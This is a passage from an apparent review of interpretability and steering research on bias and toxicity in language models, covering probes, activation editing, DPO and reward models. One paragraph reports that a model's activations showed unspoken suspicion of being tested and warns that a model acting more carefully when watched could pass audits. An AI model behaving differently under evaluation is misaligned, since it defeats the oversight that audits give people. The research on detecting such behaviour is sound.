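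Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, used a simpler design. They trained a six-layer network with 12.6 million weights to classify the last token's activation at the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The network's F1 score was 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. The WildJailbreak score is less impressive because the team used only the dataset's plainly worded prompts and left out its disguised attacks. The guard model WildGuard scored slightly higher on BeaverTails (84.4%) and slightly lower on AEGIS 2.0 (81.9%). The network ran in under a millisecond.

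Khatri and colleagues conclude that the model stores this information in linearly separable form. A six-layer network can't establish that, since it can also separate groups that no straight boundary would divide. A linear probe on the same activations would be the right test.

Both detectors return only "harmful" or "safe", so they would put a request for bomb-making instructions in the same class as a remark that Harnwick people are vermin. They also learn from human labels, as guard models do, so they miss the kinds of harm that the labellers missed.

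### Topic, stance and speaker

A detector trained on hostile texts about a subject can end up detecting the subject instead of the hostility. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros examined their probes' mistakes and found that the false alarms were mostly posts by mental-health advocates, posts with content warnings and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts used the vocabulary of self-harm, but their writers were not in distress. The posts the probes missed often used figurative language or referred to news, law or popular culture.

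A probe for demeaning text could fail in the same way. If its training set contrasts "Harnwick people are sheep" with recipes and weather reports, the probe can succeed by detecting any sentence about Harnwick people and sheep. It would then flag the sentence that defends them by citing their council elections. Researchers can test for this by scoring pairs that share a topic but differ in stance, such as the harmful statements and rebuttals that Gligorić and colleagues collected. If the probe can't separate the statements from their rebuttals, it is detecting the topic rather than the stance. Adding rebuttals to the training set as harmless examples may correct this.

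Even a probe that passes may be detecting the attitude of the text the model is reading. To condemn a hateful post, a model needs an internal representation of its hatefulness, so a strong signal for hate can come just before a good answer. A fairer measurement would compare the signal when the model summarises the bigoted ferryman's views with the signal when it gives its own assessment of the town. The signal would suggest a dehumanising judgement by the model only if it were also strong in the second case.

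### Other layers and other datasets

The direction for a concept can change from layer to layer. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros computed a self-harm direction at every layer and compared them by cosine similarity. The average similarity between neighbouring layers was 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the model and dataset. Between the first and last thirds of the network, it was only 0.14 to 0.38, so a direction from an early layer is of little use in a late one.

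The best layer to probe varies. The self-harm probes worked best at the last layer or the one before it, whereas SIREN's single-layer probes and the probes for impressions worked best around the middle or earlier. These studies differed in method as well as in the concepts they probed. The self-harm study used only the last token, while SIREN averages over the whole text. Researchers need to try every layer, choose one using some of the texts, and report its accuracy on others.

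Probes can also become much less accurate on new data. Shah and colleagues combined their 55 probes by taking the highest score, then tested them on harmful requests from another benchmark and on school maths problems. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, even though maths problems should be easy to tell from harmful requests. SIREN may have done better on unseen data partly because it was trained on seven datasets. A useful check is to train on all but one dataset and test on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

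### Readable and causal

A model's activations can encode a property that does not affect its answer. For example, a probe may read perfectly from the activations that an applicant went to school in Harnwick, even though the model's ranking depends only on qualifications. Testing whether the property affects the ranking requires changing the activation that encodes it and seeing whether the ranking changes.

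One such test, called ablation, removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − ((h·w) / (w·w)) w

If removing the direction closes the gap between Harnwick applicants and others, the model was using something along that direction. The removal should leave the model's other abilities intact, and removing a random direction instead should not close the gap.

Shah and colleagues removed all 55 of their directions and gave the model 100 harmful requests. The share of safe answers rose from 89% to 91%, a difference of two prompts. When the team removed a category's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was also highly accurate. The information was still there in another form and the model could have kept using it, so the small change in answers doesn't show that the directions don't matter. Pushing the activations along the main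 shared direction changed the answers considerably, so a direction can be enough to change behaviour even if it isn't the only one the model relies on.

Deas and McKeown found a link between low competence scores and hedging, but it still needs a test of this kind. One could keep a user's message the same, shift only the activation along the competence direction and count the hedges. Some features influence behaviour much more than others. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer behaviour.

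### Turning activations into text

Probes answer questions that someone has already thought of, and the features of a sparse autoencoder need interpreting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a method that produces readable descriptions without labels. One copy of a language model receives an activation h and writes a description z. Another copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error

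|h − R(z)|²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. In the models they tested, the reconstructions accounted for 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

One of their cases involves an unspoken assumption about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Well before any Russian appeared, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as someone whose first language was Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

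The team also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects the model's output. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the description mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description to mention a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time.

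The descriptions can be false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the prompt, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that claims about a model's reasoning are harder to verify. A copy of the model under study writes the descriptions, and it begins with the same associations as that model, so if it describes a Harnwick applicant as docile, it may have supplied the stereotype itself. Comparing descriptions over many matched applications would not rule this out. Editing the word "docile" in the description and checking whether the applicant's rank changes would give better evidence.

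In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the descriptions of its activations showed signs 16% of the time that it suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the figure was below 1%. A model that behaves more carefully when it suspects a test could pass an audit for bias and still treat real applicants unequally.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. In May, Anthropic published a method for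 turning activations into text, but called it impractical for large-scale monitoring during training because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. The descriptions can also be wrong, so the company looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

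## Correcting judgements by changing activations

If a probe shows that listing Harnwick's secondary school shifts a model's activations towards "not very capable", anyone who runs the model on their own machines can shift the activations back before they reach the next layer. This is called steering, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged. Developers can also steer during training, when the weights adapt to it.

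### Add, remove or reset

The three main operations all use a direction u of length 1, usually a difference of means. The position of an activation h along u is h·u.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) points from applications that list other schools towards those that list Harnwick's. The activations of Harnwick applications average 10 along u, and those of the others average 6. Two applications are identical except for the school. The Harnwick one has the activation h = (5, 10), so h·u = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. The other has h = (2, 6), so h·u = 6.

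- Adding a steering vector: h′ = h + αu, where α sets the strength of the push and its sign sets which way it goes.
- Ablation, which removes the component along u: h′ = h − (h·u)u.
- Affine editing, which resets that component to a fixed value b: h′ = h − (h·u − b)u. A natural choice for b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, here 8.

| Operation | Harnwick application | Position along u | Other application | Position along u |
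|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 10) | 11 | (2, 6) | 6 |
| Add −4u | (2.6, 6.8) | 7 | (−0.4, 2.8) | 2 |
| Ablate | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| Affine edit, b = 8 | (3.2, 7.6) | 8 | (3.2, 7.6) | 8 |

Adding the same vector to every application moves both scores and leaves the gap of 5 between them. To close the gap this way, the program would have to identify the applicants from Harnwick and treat them differently. Adding a vector is better suited to pushing everything a model writes in one direction, for instance away from abuse.

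Ablation and affine editing both make the two applications identical at this layer. But ordinary applications in this example have values between about 6 and 11, so after ablation the later layers receive a value unlike any they normally process. Affine editing keeps the value in the usual range.

### Interview rates and realistic prompts

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied affine editing to models making hiring decisions. In early trials, plain ablation left the Gemma-3 models unable to give a valid answer.

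Earlier studies had changed the names on CVs and found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this with short prompts. They then kept the instruction and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then showed gaps of up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, for example, the gap grew from 2 points to 11.

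Every gap favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, the same direction Törnberg found when he asked models whether people were hireable. The gaps stayed about as large when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor.

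Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using short invented scenarios from an older study rather than CVs. They divided each coordinate of each difference of means by that coordinate's standard deviation, rescaled the result to length 1, and applied the affine edit at every token and every layer. The edit requires access to the activations, so they could apply it only to four open-weight models. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 points in settings where the models had not been biased.

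The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

One test closely resembles the Harnwick case. The researchers replaced the names with a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. The edit removed most of this gap too, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. This is good evidence that the models were responding to inferred race and not just to the colleges' prestige. However, a direction that separates names may also carry some information about class or region.

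The study covered only two races and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked a job description. Ul Haq and colleagues' results for two GPT-6 models suggest that newer models may behave differently.

### Making a model represent race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reduced bias by doing the opposite. They wrote 9,232 prompts for Llama 3 models, most of them using the words "black" and "white". Some asked directly whether the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Others asked the model to pair such words itself, without mentioning race. An unbiased model would reject the direct statements and, in the pairing task, match "black" with the negative word half the time.

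| Answers biased against "black", Llama 3 70B | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairing task | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Alignment, the training that turns a base model into a well-behaved assistant, nearly eliminated the bias in one task and increased it in the other. To find out why, Sun and colleagues studied the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations of "black" and "white" from pairing prompts into a question asking whether a blank referred to race or colour, and measured how the answer shifted. In the aligned model, these activations pushed the answer towards colour about as strongly as activations from prompts explicitly about colours. In the base model, they had little effect. Sun and colleagues propose that alignment trains a model to avoid biased answers about race, but that this training has no effect when the activations represent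 only a colour.

They tested the explanation by taking the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and substituting them for those words' original activations in the pairing prompts, ten layers at a time. This replaces the whole activation, so it is less targeted than any of the three methods above. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Substitution worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18.

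It is debatable how much of the 97.3% is racial prejudice. English uses black for guilt and white for innocence, and many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever it can plausibly be read as racial, which is a reasonable standard for text that people will read. But the model was probably pairing colours before the substitution and at least partly pairing races after it, so the drop doesn't show that the model's associations with Black people improved.

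### Whether the two results conflict

One team reduced bias by removing race from the activations and the other by adding it. However, the experiments had little else in common.

| | Hiring study | *Aligned but Blind* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether to interview a candidate | Pair words |
| Cue | A name or a college | "Black" and "white", which could be colours |
| Change | Reset race and gender at every token and layer | Replace the activations of two words, best in early layers |
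| Bias beforehand | In favour of Black candidates | Against "black" |
| Unbiased result | No gap in interview rates | 50% of pairings |

The results are compatible. In the hiring task, the model could infer race from the names and colleges, and race affected its decision, so removing that information could change the decision. In the pairing task, the aligned model barely represented race, so removing it would probably have changed little.

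When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of colours, the aligned 70B model gave the biased pairing 38.5% of the time, below the unbiased 50%. Unless refusals lowered that figure, the model favoured the Black names, as the models in the hiring study did.

A single mechanism could therefore explain both studies. Alignment training may have taught the model to give fewer anti-Black answers whenever it represents race, and the model may sometimes overcorrect. Removing the representation of race would stop both the correction and the overcorrection, while adding it would trigger the correction. If so, strengthening the race direction in the hiring task should widen the gap in favour of Black candidates. Neither team tried this, but anyone could test it by running both tasks with both changes on one open-weight model.

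The teams' general recommendations are harder to reconcile than their results, and which one is better depends on how the model is used. An employer who wants the same decision regardless of the applicant's race has good reason to reset the race direction. But there is good reason to leave that direction unchanged in a service that must detect remarks that demean a group, because a model that no longer represents the group may fail to recognise the insult.

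Resetting a race direction won't help if African American English lowers a writer's rating without the model representing race. The college result suggests that a direction derived from names can pick up some indirect cues, but neither study tested dialect.

### Choosing which parts to steer

Most detoxification methods add a vector to the model's activations, because reducing toxicity requires shifting them in one direction. This shift also disrupts harmless text, so much of the work published in 2026 steers fewer parts of the network or fewer tokens to limit the damage.

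A common measure of the damage is perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p over the tokens of a text, where p is the probability a model gives each token. A perplexity of 13 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as an even choice among 13 tokens. Higher values usually mean less natural text.

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) steers only some attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. LLaMA-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads. An older method picks the heads from which a probe can best tell toxic text from harmless text, whether or not those heads affect what the model writes. CausalDetox instead ranks heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that the text would be toxic if the head carried a given feature and would not be toxic if it didn't.

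Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They fit a regression that predicts toxicity from the head's activation and a 32-number summary of what all the heads share, such as topic and style. Roughly, a head ranks high if its activation still predicts toxicity when the summary is held constant. The ranking's accuracy is limited by how well the summary captures these shared factors, and the researchers do not claim full causal identification.

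For each chosen head, they then add a vector that points from toxic sentences to harmless paraphrases of them. These results are for LLaMA-3-8B continuing sentences from ParaDetox, a collection of toxic sentences with polite rewrites. Toxicity is a classifier's average score from 0 to 1, and another model rated fluency from 0 to 2.

| Heads steered | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
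| None | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.386 | 13.3 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.226 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

In the last row, toxicity almost disappears because much of the text no longer makes sense. A toxicity score reported without a fluency score is therefore nearly useless for judging a steering method.

The older way of choosing heads reached a toxicity of 0.379 and a perplexity of 15.0 on the same data. CausalDetox's toxicity of 0.364 is lower by less than the reported variation, so the better evidence for the new ranking is that it reduces fluency less. In a small blind test, two people rated 60 texts, and average toxicity was 0.240 without steering and 0.184 with it, a difference of about three toxic texts in 60.

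Changing activations in 18 heads at strength 5 lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 51.4% to 48.4%. This setting is milder than the one used for the main results, which changed 36 heads.

### Steering only when needed

Other methods decide at each token whether to steer. One of them, DSAS, uses a probe to estimate how toxic the current context is and scales the push accordingly. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, point out that DSAS still pushes every coordinate of the activation, including those that have nothing to do with toxicity and those that already have harmless values. They add two gates for each coordinate d:

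h′_d = h_d + α · g · s_d · p_d · v_d

Here v is the steering vector and g, between 0 and 1, is the token's gate. The gate s_d, which the team computes once in advance, is 1 if coordinate d reliably differs between toxic and harmless examples, and 0 otherwise. The method recomputes the gate p_d at every token. This gate is 1 only if the coordinate's current value is more likely under a bell curve fitted to toxic examples than under one fitted to harmless examples. For example, if the two curves are equally wide, with an average of 2 for toxic examples and 0 for harmless ones, the method steers that coordinate only when its value is above 1.

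The team had models continue prompts that tend to produce toxic text. It measured general ability on MMLU by the average probability that a model gave to the correct answer, which is more sensitive than accuracy.

| Model and method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, no steering | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 |
| With DSAS | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 |
| With DSAS and GAPS | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 |
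| Qwen-3 1.7B, no steering | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| With DSAS | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| With DSAS and GAPS | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

For each method, the team reports the steering strength that gave the least toxicity while perplexity rose by no more than 5% and the MMLU probability fell by no more than 3%. Steering with the gates can therefore still degrade the model, but it reduces toxicity more within the same limits. Most of the benefit comes from the gate p_d, which on its own lowered Gemma's toxicity rate to 1.26% and Qwen's to 1.86%. Adding the other gate made Qwen's result slightly worse.

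Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, used a much simpler method that steers at each token with probability p, without checking whether the text is toxic. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, steering a random half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the reduction in toxicity. On Gemma-2 2B, steering about half the tokens lowered the average toxicity score by 0.237, compared with 0.263 when steering nearly 90% of them.

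Perplexity and repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. The method also needed other safeguards, such as restoring each steered activation to its original length. On one set of Gemma's outputs, these safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to about 30. Eshraghi and colleagues report no test of general ability. They found that the best strength rises as the share of steered tokens falls, so frequency and strength are partly interchangeable. Weaker steering at every token might therefore work about as well as steering randomly chosen tokens.

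All three studies measured toxicity with classifiers, which respond strongly to rude words. In one of Eshraghi and colleagues' examples, the unsteered model wrote that the speaker was depressed, and included an expletive. After steering, it wrote that the speaker was tired of it all. The toxicity score fell from 0.17 to almost zero, although neither version demeaned anyone. These methods may also reduce contempt for groups, but a lower toxicity score doesn't show that they do, and none of the studies tested a polite judgement like the one about Harnwick's applicants.

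### Pushing one value and moving others

Steering can also change judgements that nobody meant to change. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*, call this value leakage. The donation study with the same name uses the term in a different sense. Yang, Wang and colleagues use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes achievement, power, benevolence and tradition. When they steered Llama 3 8B towards achievement by adding a vector, its answers also favoured power and stimulation more often.

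For each value, the team asked 100 questions about everyday dilemmas and had another model count the answers that clearly favoured that value. The leakage from a steered value i to another value j is

leakage = max(rise in j when steering i, 0) / rise in j when steering j itself

Suppose steering towards achievement raises the share of answers favouring power from 10% to 22%, and steering towards power raises it from 10% to 40%. The leakage is then 12/30, or 0.4. For ConVA, an existing method that adds vectors, leakage averaged 0.673 over all pairs of different values.

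The team's own method, NeVA, edits individual neurons in the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. Each neuron k there adds a fixed vector v_k to the activation, multiplied by a number m_k that depends on the input. NeVA trains a probe for the value, finds the neurons whose vectors point most nearly along the probe's direction or against it, and typically edits the top 3%:

m′_k = m_k (1 + sign(m_k) · sign(s_k) · β)

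where s_k is the cosine similarity between v_k and the probe's direction. With β = 0.9, a neuron that points along the direction goes from 2 to 3.8 and one that points against it goes from 2 to 0.2. Contributions towards the value nearly double, and contributions against it shrink by 90%.

Average leakage fell to 0.402, and more of the remaining leakage was between related values. NeVA was also the stronger method. The share of answers favouring achievement was 6% without steering, 28% with ConVA and 52% with NeVA. At least 97% of answers with NeVA were grammatical. Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 65.7% to 64.1% with either method, while Qwen2.5-7B's was almost unchanged with NeVA.

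The comparison of leakage somewhat favours NeVA. The leakage score divides by the gain from direct steering, and ConVA barely raised some values, including power and conformity, even when it targeted them. A leak of 10 points counts as 0.5 when direct steering gains 20 points but only 0.25 when it gains 40, so NeVA would score better even if it leaked just as much. The score also leaves out decreases, so it would not show if steering towards power made a model less concerned for other people's welfare.

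Steering can also make the model's answers one-sided, which this test counts as success because it marks a balanced answer as failing to favour the value. One question was whether David should help a friend move house if it meant missing a weekend away with his partner. When steered towards benevolence, the model answered "Of course!" and listed ways to help, without mentioning the partner.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Schwartz's values overlap by design, so no edit can completely isolate one from related values. NeVA handles one value at a time, and combining edits for conflicting values may be unstable. The tests also used single questions, so they don't show what happens over a long conversation. A developer who wanted a model to show equal regard for every group would probably need to change several values together, the use for which NeVA is least tested.

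### Predicting side effects in advance

A steering method that works on one model can have the opposite effect on another. In *Same Values, Different Languages?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards twelve Chinese social values, such as equality, integrity and patriotism. One existing method raised Mistral 7B's average support for these values in Chinese by 19.7 points but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's by 4.1. Xu and colleagues' own method adds a vector only in the layers that best separate the two choices in a dilemma, and only when the activation is already close enough to the value's direction. It raised support in every model and language they compared, though by only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-32B in Japanese.

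The usual way to discover such problems is to steer and then test everything else. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks whether cheap measurements made beforehand could identify the risky directions. For a small push along a direction d, the change in another feature j is approximately

α ∇φ_j · d

where ∇φ_j is the direction in which feature j is most sensitive. A direction that overlaps with many others should therefore disturb many features.

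Duan steered 300 features in each of four models and measured stability and collateral. Stability, scored from 0 to 1, is how closely the effect in each context matches the average effect. Collateral is the number of other features that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. Duan then used a simple regression to predict both from properties such as how crowded a feature's direction is, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how directly it affects the next token.

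The predictions were useful, but more so in some models than in others. In Llama 3.1 8B, features that the regression rated clean had about a quarter less collateral than those it rated messy (0.209 against 0.281), but their effects were not significantly more stable. In Pythia-70M, the clean features had more stable effects but no clear difference in collateral. In GPT-2 small they were better on both measures, and in Gemma-2 2B they had only slightly less collateral. The best single predictor also differed between models, so a developer would have to refit the regression for each one.

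Even Llama's supposedly clean features had an average stability of only 0.22, so a feature's effect in any one context bore little resemblance to its average effect. Duan sampled features from ordinary encyclopedia text and did not look for any connected with contempt or social groups. Until someone tests such features, a developer who steers a model to treat Harnwick's applicants fairly has to check how the steered model treats other applicants.

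## Correcting judgements by fine-tuning and editing weights

Steering has to run every time the model does. Changing the weights builds the correction into the model, so everyone who runs the new weights gets it. Developers can train the whole network on many examples or change only a few layers.

### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from examples that each contain a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. A frozen copy of the model from before training serves as a reference. For any answer y, let

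r(y) = log [ P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ]

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Training minimises

−log σ(β (r(y₊) − r(y₋)))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A larger β makes the loss level off sooner, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

In the earlier example, the model continued "People from Harnwick are" with "friendly" 87% of the time, "stubborn" 12% and "sheep" 1.6%. Suppose raters prefer "friendly" to "sheep". Before training, both values of r are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training cuts "sheep" to 0.4% and the lost probability goes to the other two words, r is about 0.01 for "friendly" and −1.39 for "sheep". With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

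The loss depends only on the gap between the two values of r. It would be almost the same if "friendly" became half as likely and "sheep" an eighth as likely. The probability they lost would then go to answers that no rater had compared. Training on such pairs may also leave covert bias in place, as training on human feedback did in Hofmann and colleagues' tests.

### What DPO changes inside a model

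In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues trained four models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. They then had the models continue 1,199 prompts known to provoke extreme toxicity. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.5 to between 0.19 and 0.25.

To find out how, they looked at the neurons in the part of each layer that NeVA edits. Their contributions add up to that part's output:

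output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …

Neuron i has a value vector v_i, set by the weights, and an activation m_i. The team trained a probe w to recognise toxic comments and measured how far each neuron pushes the output along the probe's direction, m_i (v_i·w) / |w|. Because activations in these networks can be slightly negative, a neuron can reduce its push in four ways. In this invented example, each value vector has a component of +1 or −1 along the toxic direction.

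| Group | Component | Activation before and after | Push before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | +1 | 2.0, 1.9 | 2.0, 1.9 |
| Toxic, negative | +1 | −0.5, −0.6 | −0.5, −0.6 |
| Anti-toxic, positive | −1 | 2.0, 2.1 | −2.0, −2.1 |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −1 | −0.5, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.4 |

Every push falls by only 0.1, but the total goes from 0 to −0.4.

Lee and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024 that DPO works mainly by damping a few "toxic neurons", whose value vectors promote swear words and slurs. Yang and colleagues tested this by patching, which meant setting only the chosen neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO and measuring toxicity again. Patching the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B. They then patched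 all the neurons whose push toward toxicity had fallen, group by group.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 Medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma-2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxic, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| Plus anti-toxic, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| Plus toxic, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| Plus anti-toxic, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
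| DPO itself | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

In Llama, each group makes up about a quarter of these neurons and accounts for a similar share of the fall in push. In the other models, the positive toxic and negative anti-toxic groups account for most of the fall. Group sizes are most uneven in GPT-2 Medium, where 51% of the neurons are negative anti-toxic, 39% negative toxic, 7% positive toxic, and 3% positive anti-toxic. The successive drops in the table don't measure each group's share of the fall, because the effect of patching a group depends on which groups the team had already patched.

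The important finding is how widely DPO spreads the change, not that the four groups exist, since any neuron whose push towards toxicity falls must belong to one of them. After training, between 52% and 58% of all neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more, so the drop in toxicity was the net result of many small changes in both directions. Patching beat DPO in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, probably because it left out the neurons that pushed more towards toxicity after DPO.

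The grouping also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the team tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, many neurons pushed towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

### Toxic content that stays in the weights

DPO barely changed the value vectors, whose cosine similarity before and after training was 0.99. The vectors that promote slurs are therefore still in the model, which now uses them a little less and offsets their effect a little more. Yang and colleagues infer that a small disruption almost anywhere in the network could bring the toxic behaviour back. They did not test this, but they cite Wei and colleagues, who undid safety training by removing a selected 3% of a model's weights.

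The training also had side effects, despite the thin spread. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 7 to about 15, although a measure of word overlap with real Wikipedia sentences hardly changed.

### Reward models that mark down identity terms

Many developers train a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers. The reward model scores each answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring ones. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

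Two models from the same developer scored words quite differently. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", while the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, but also to "blacks". The Llama model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score.

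Both nouns can sound derogatory, so the low scores might reflect the wording more than the group. However, a comparison with human rankings suggests that wording may not fully explain them. On the website EloEverything, visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, and Christian and colleagues collected 1.8 million of these choices. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 entries, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The visitors are not a representative sample, and they see pictures that are not given to the models. The models also ranked "Human sexual activity" about 5,900th, compared with 45th for the visitors, which suggests that the models give low scores to many subjects that can lead to unsafe answers.

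The results for short phrases also look more like avoidance than hostility. When Christian and colleagues searched for the Gemma model's lowest-scoring answers, they found "Jews" among them for both the greatest thing ever and the worst thing ever. A model that rated Jews as bad should have given the word a high score as the worst thing ever. They suspect that identity terms appear too often in the rejected answers used for safety training, but they could not check because developers document this data so poorly.

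A standard result shows how such a score could affect the trained model. If training maximises the score s(y) with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the reference model, the ideal outcome is

P(y | x) ∝ P_ref(y | x) · e^(s(y)/β)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write two accurate biographies of a mayor, one of which mentions that she is Jewish. If the reward model scores that one 0.5 lower and β is 0.5, its odds fall by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The model would then mention that she is Jewish 27% of the time instead of 50%. No single biography would be offensive, but the omissions would make the group less visible over thousands of biographies.

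Christian and colleagues did not train a language model with these scores, so the size of any such effect is unknown. DPO could absorb the same bias because it learns from the same kind of comparisons, and it has no separate reward model to inspect.

### Editing a few layers

Researchers originally developed model editing to update facts, such as who conducts an orchestra. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, adapted it to stereotypes. Their examples come in threes, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" completed with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (its opposite) or "fish" (nonsense). The method has three steps:

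1. For a batch of examples, compute how each weight in the chosen layers affects the difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped sentence and its opposite.
2. Feed the result to a small editor network, which outputs a change to those weights.
3. Add the change to the model.

The editor network learns by minimising

KL(P_s ‖ P_a) + KL(P_a ‖ P_s) + λ KL(P_n ‖ P′_n)

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The first two terms bring the model's predictions for the stereotyped sentence (P_s) and its opposite (P_a) closer together. The last term penalises any change in the model's prediction for the nonsense sentence from before the edit (P_n) to after it (P′_n).

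The team found that editing the last few layers did less damage than editing the first few. In the table, the ideal stereotype preference is 50%. "Sensible" is the share of comparisons in which the model ranks a meaningful sentence above nonsense.

| Model and bias | Prefers the stereotype, before | After | Sensible, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, gender | 72.3% | 49.2% | 95.8% | 82.4% |
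| Llama 3 8B, race | 65.0% | 53.5% | 92.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral 7B, gender | 70.2% | 46.2% | 93.6% | 84.8% |
| Mistral 7B, race | 65.0% | 51.5% | 89.8% | 81.2% |

After the gender edit, Llama chose nonsense in about 18% of comparisons, up from 4%, though Xu and colleagues describe the harm to language ability as slight. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, fell from 70.0% to 65.2%, but its scores on two other general tests changed by less than two points.

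The stereotype scores are also less impressive than they look. A model that strongly preferred the stereotype in half the sentences and its opposite in the other half would get the ideal score of 50%. And during testing, the editor computes its changes from the test sentences, so the scores mainly show that it can balance the model's preferences on sentences it has been given.

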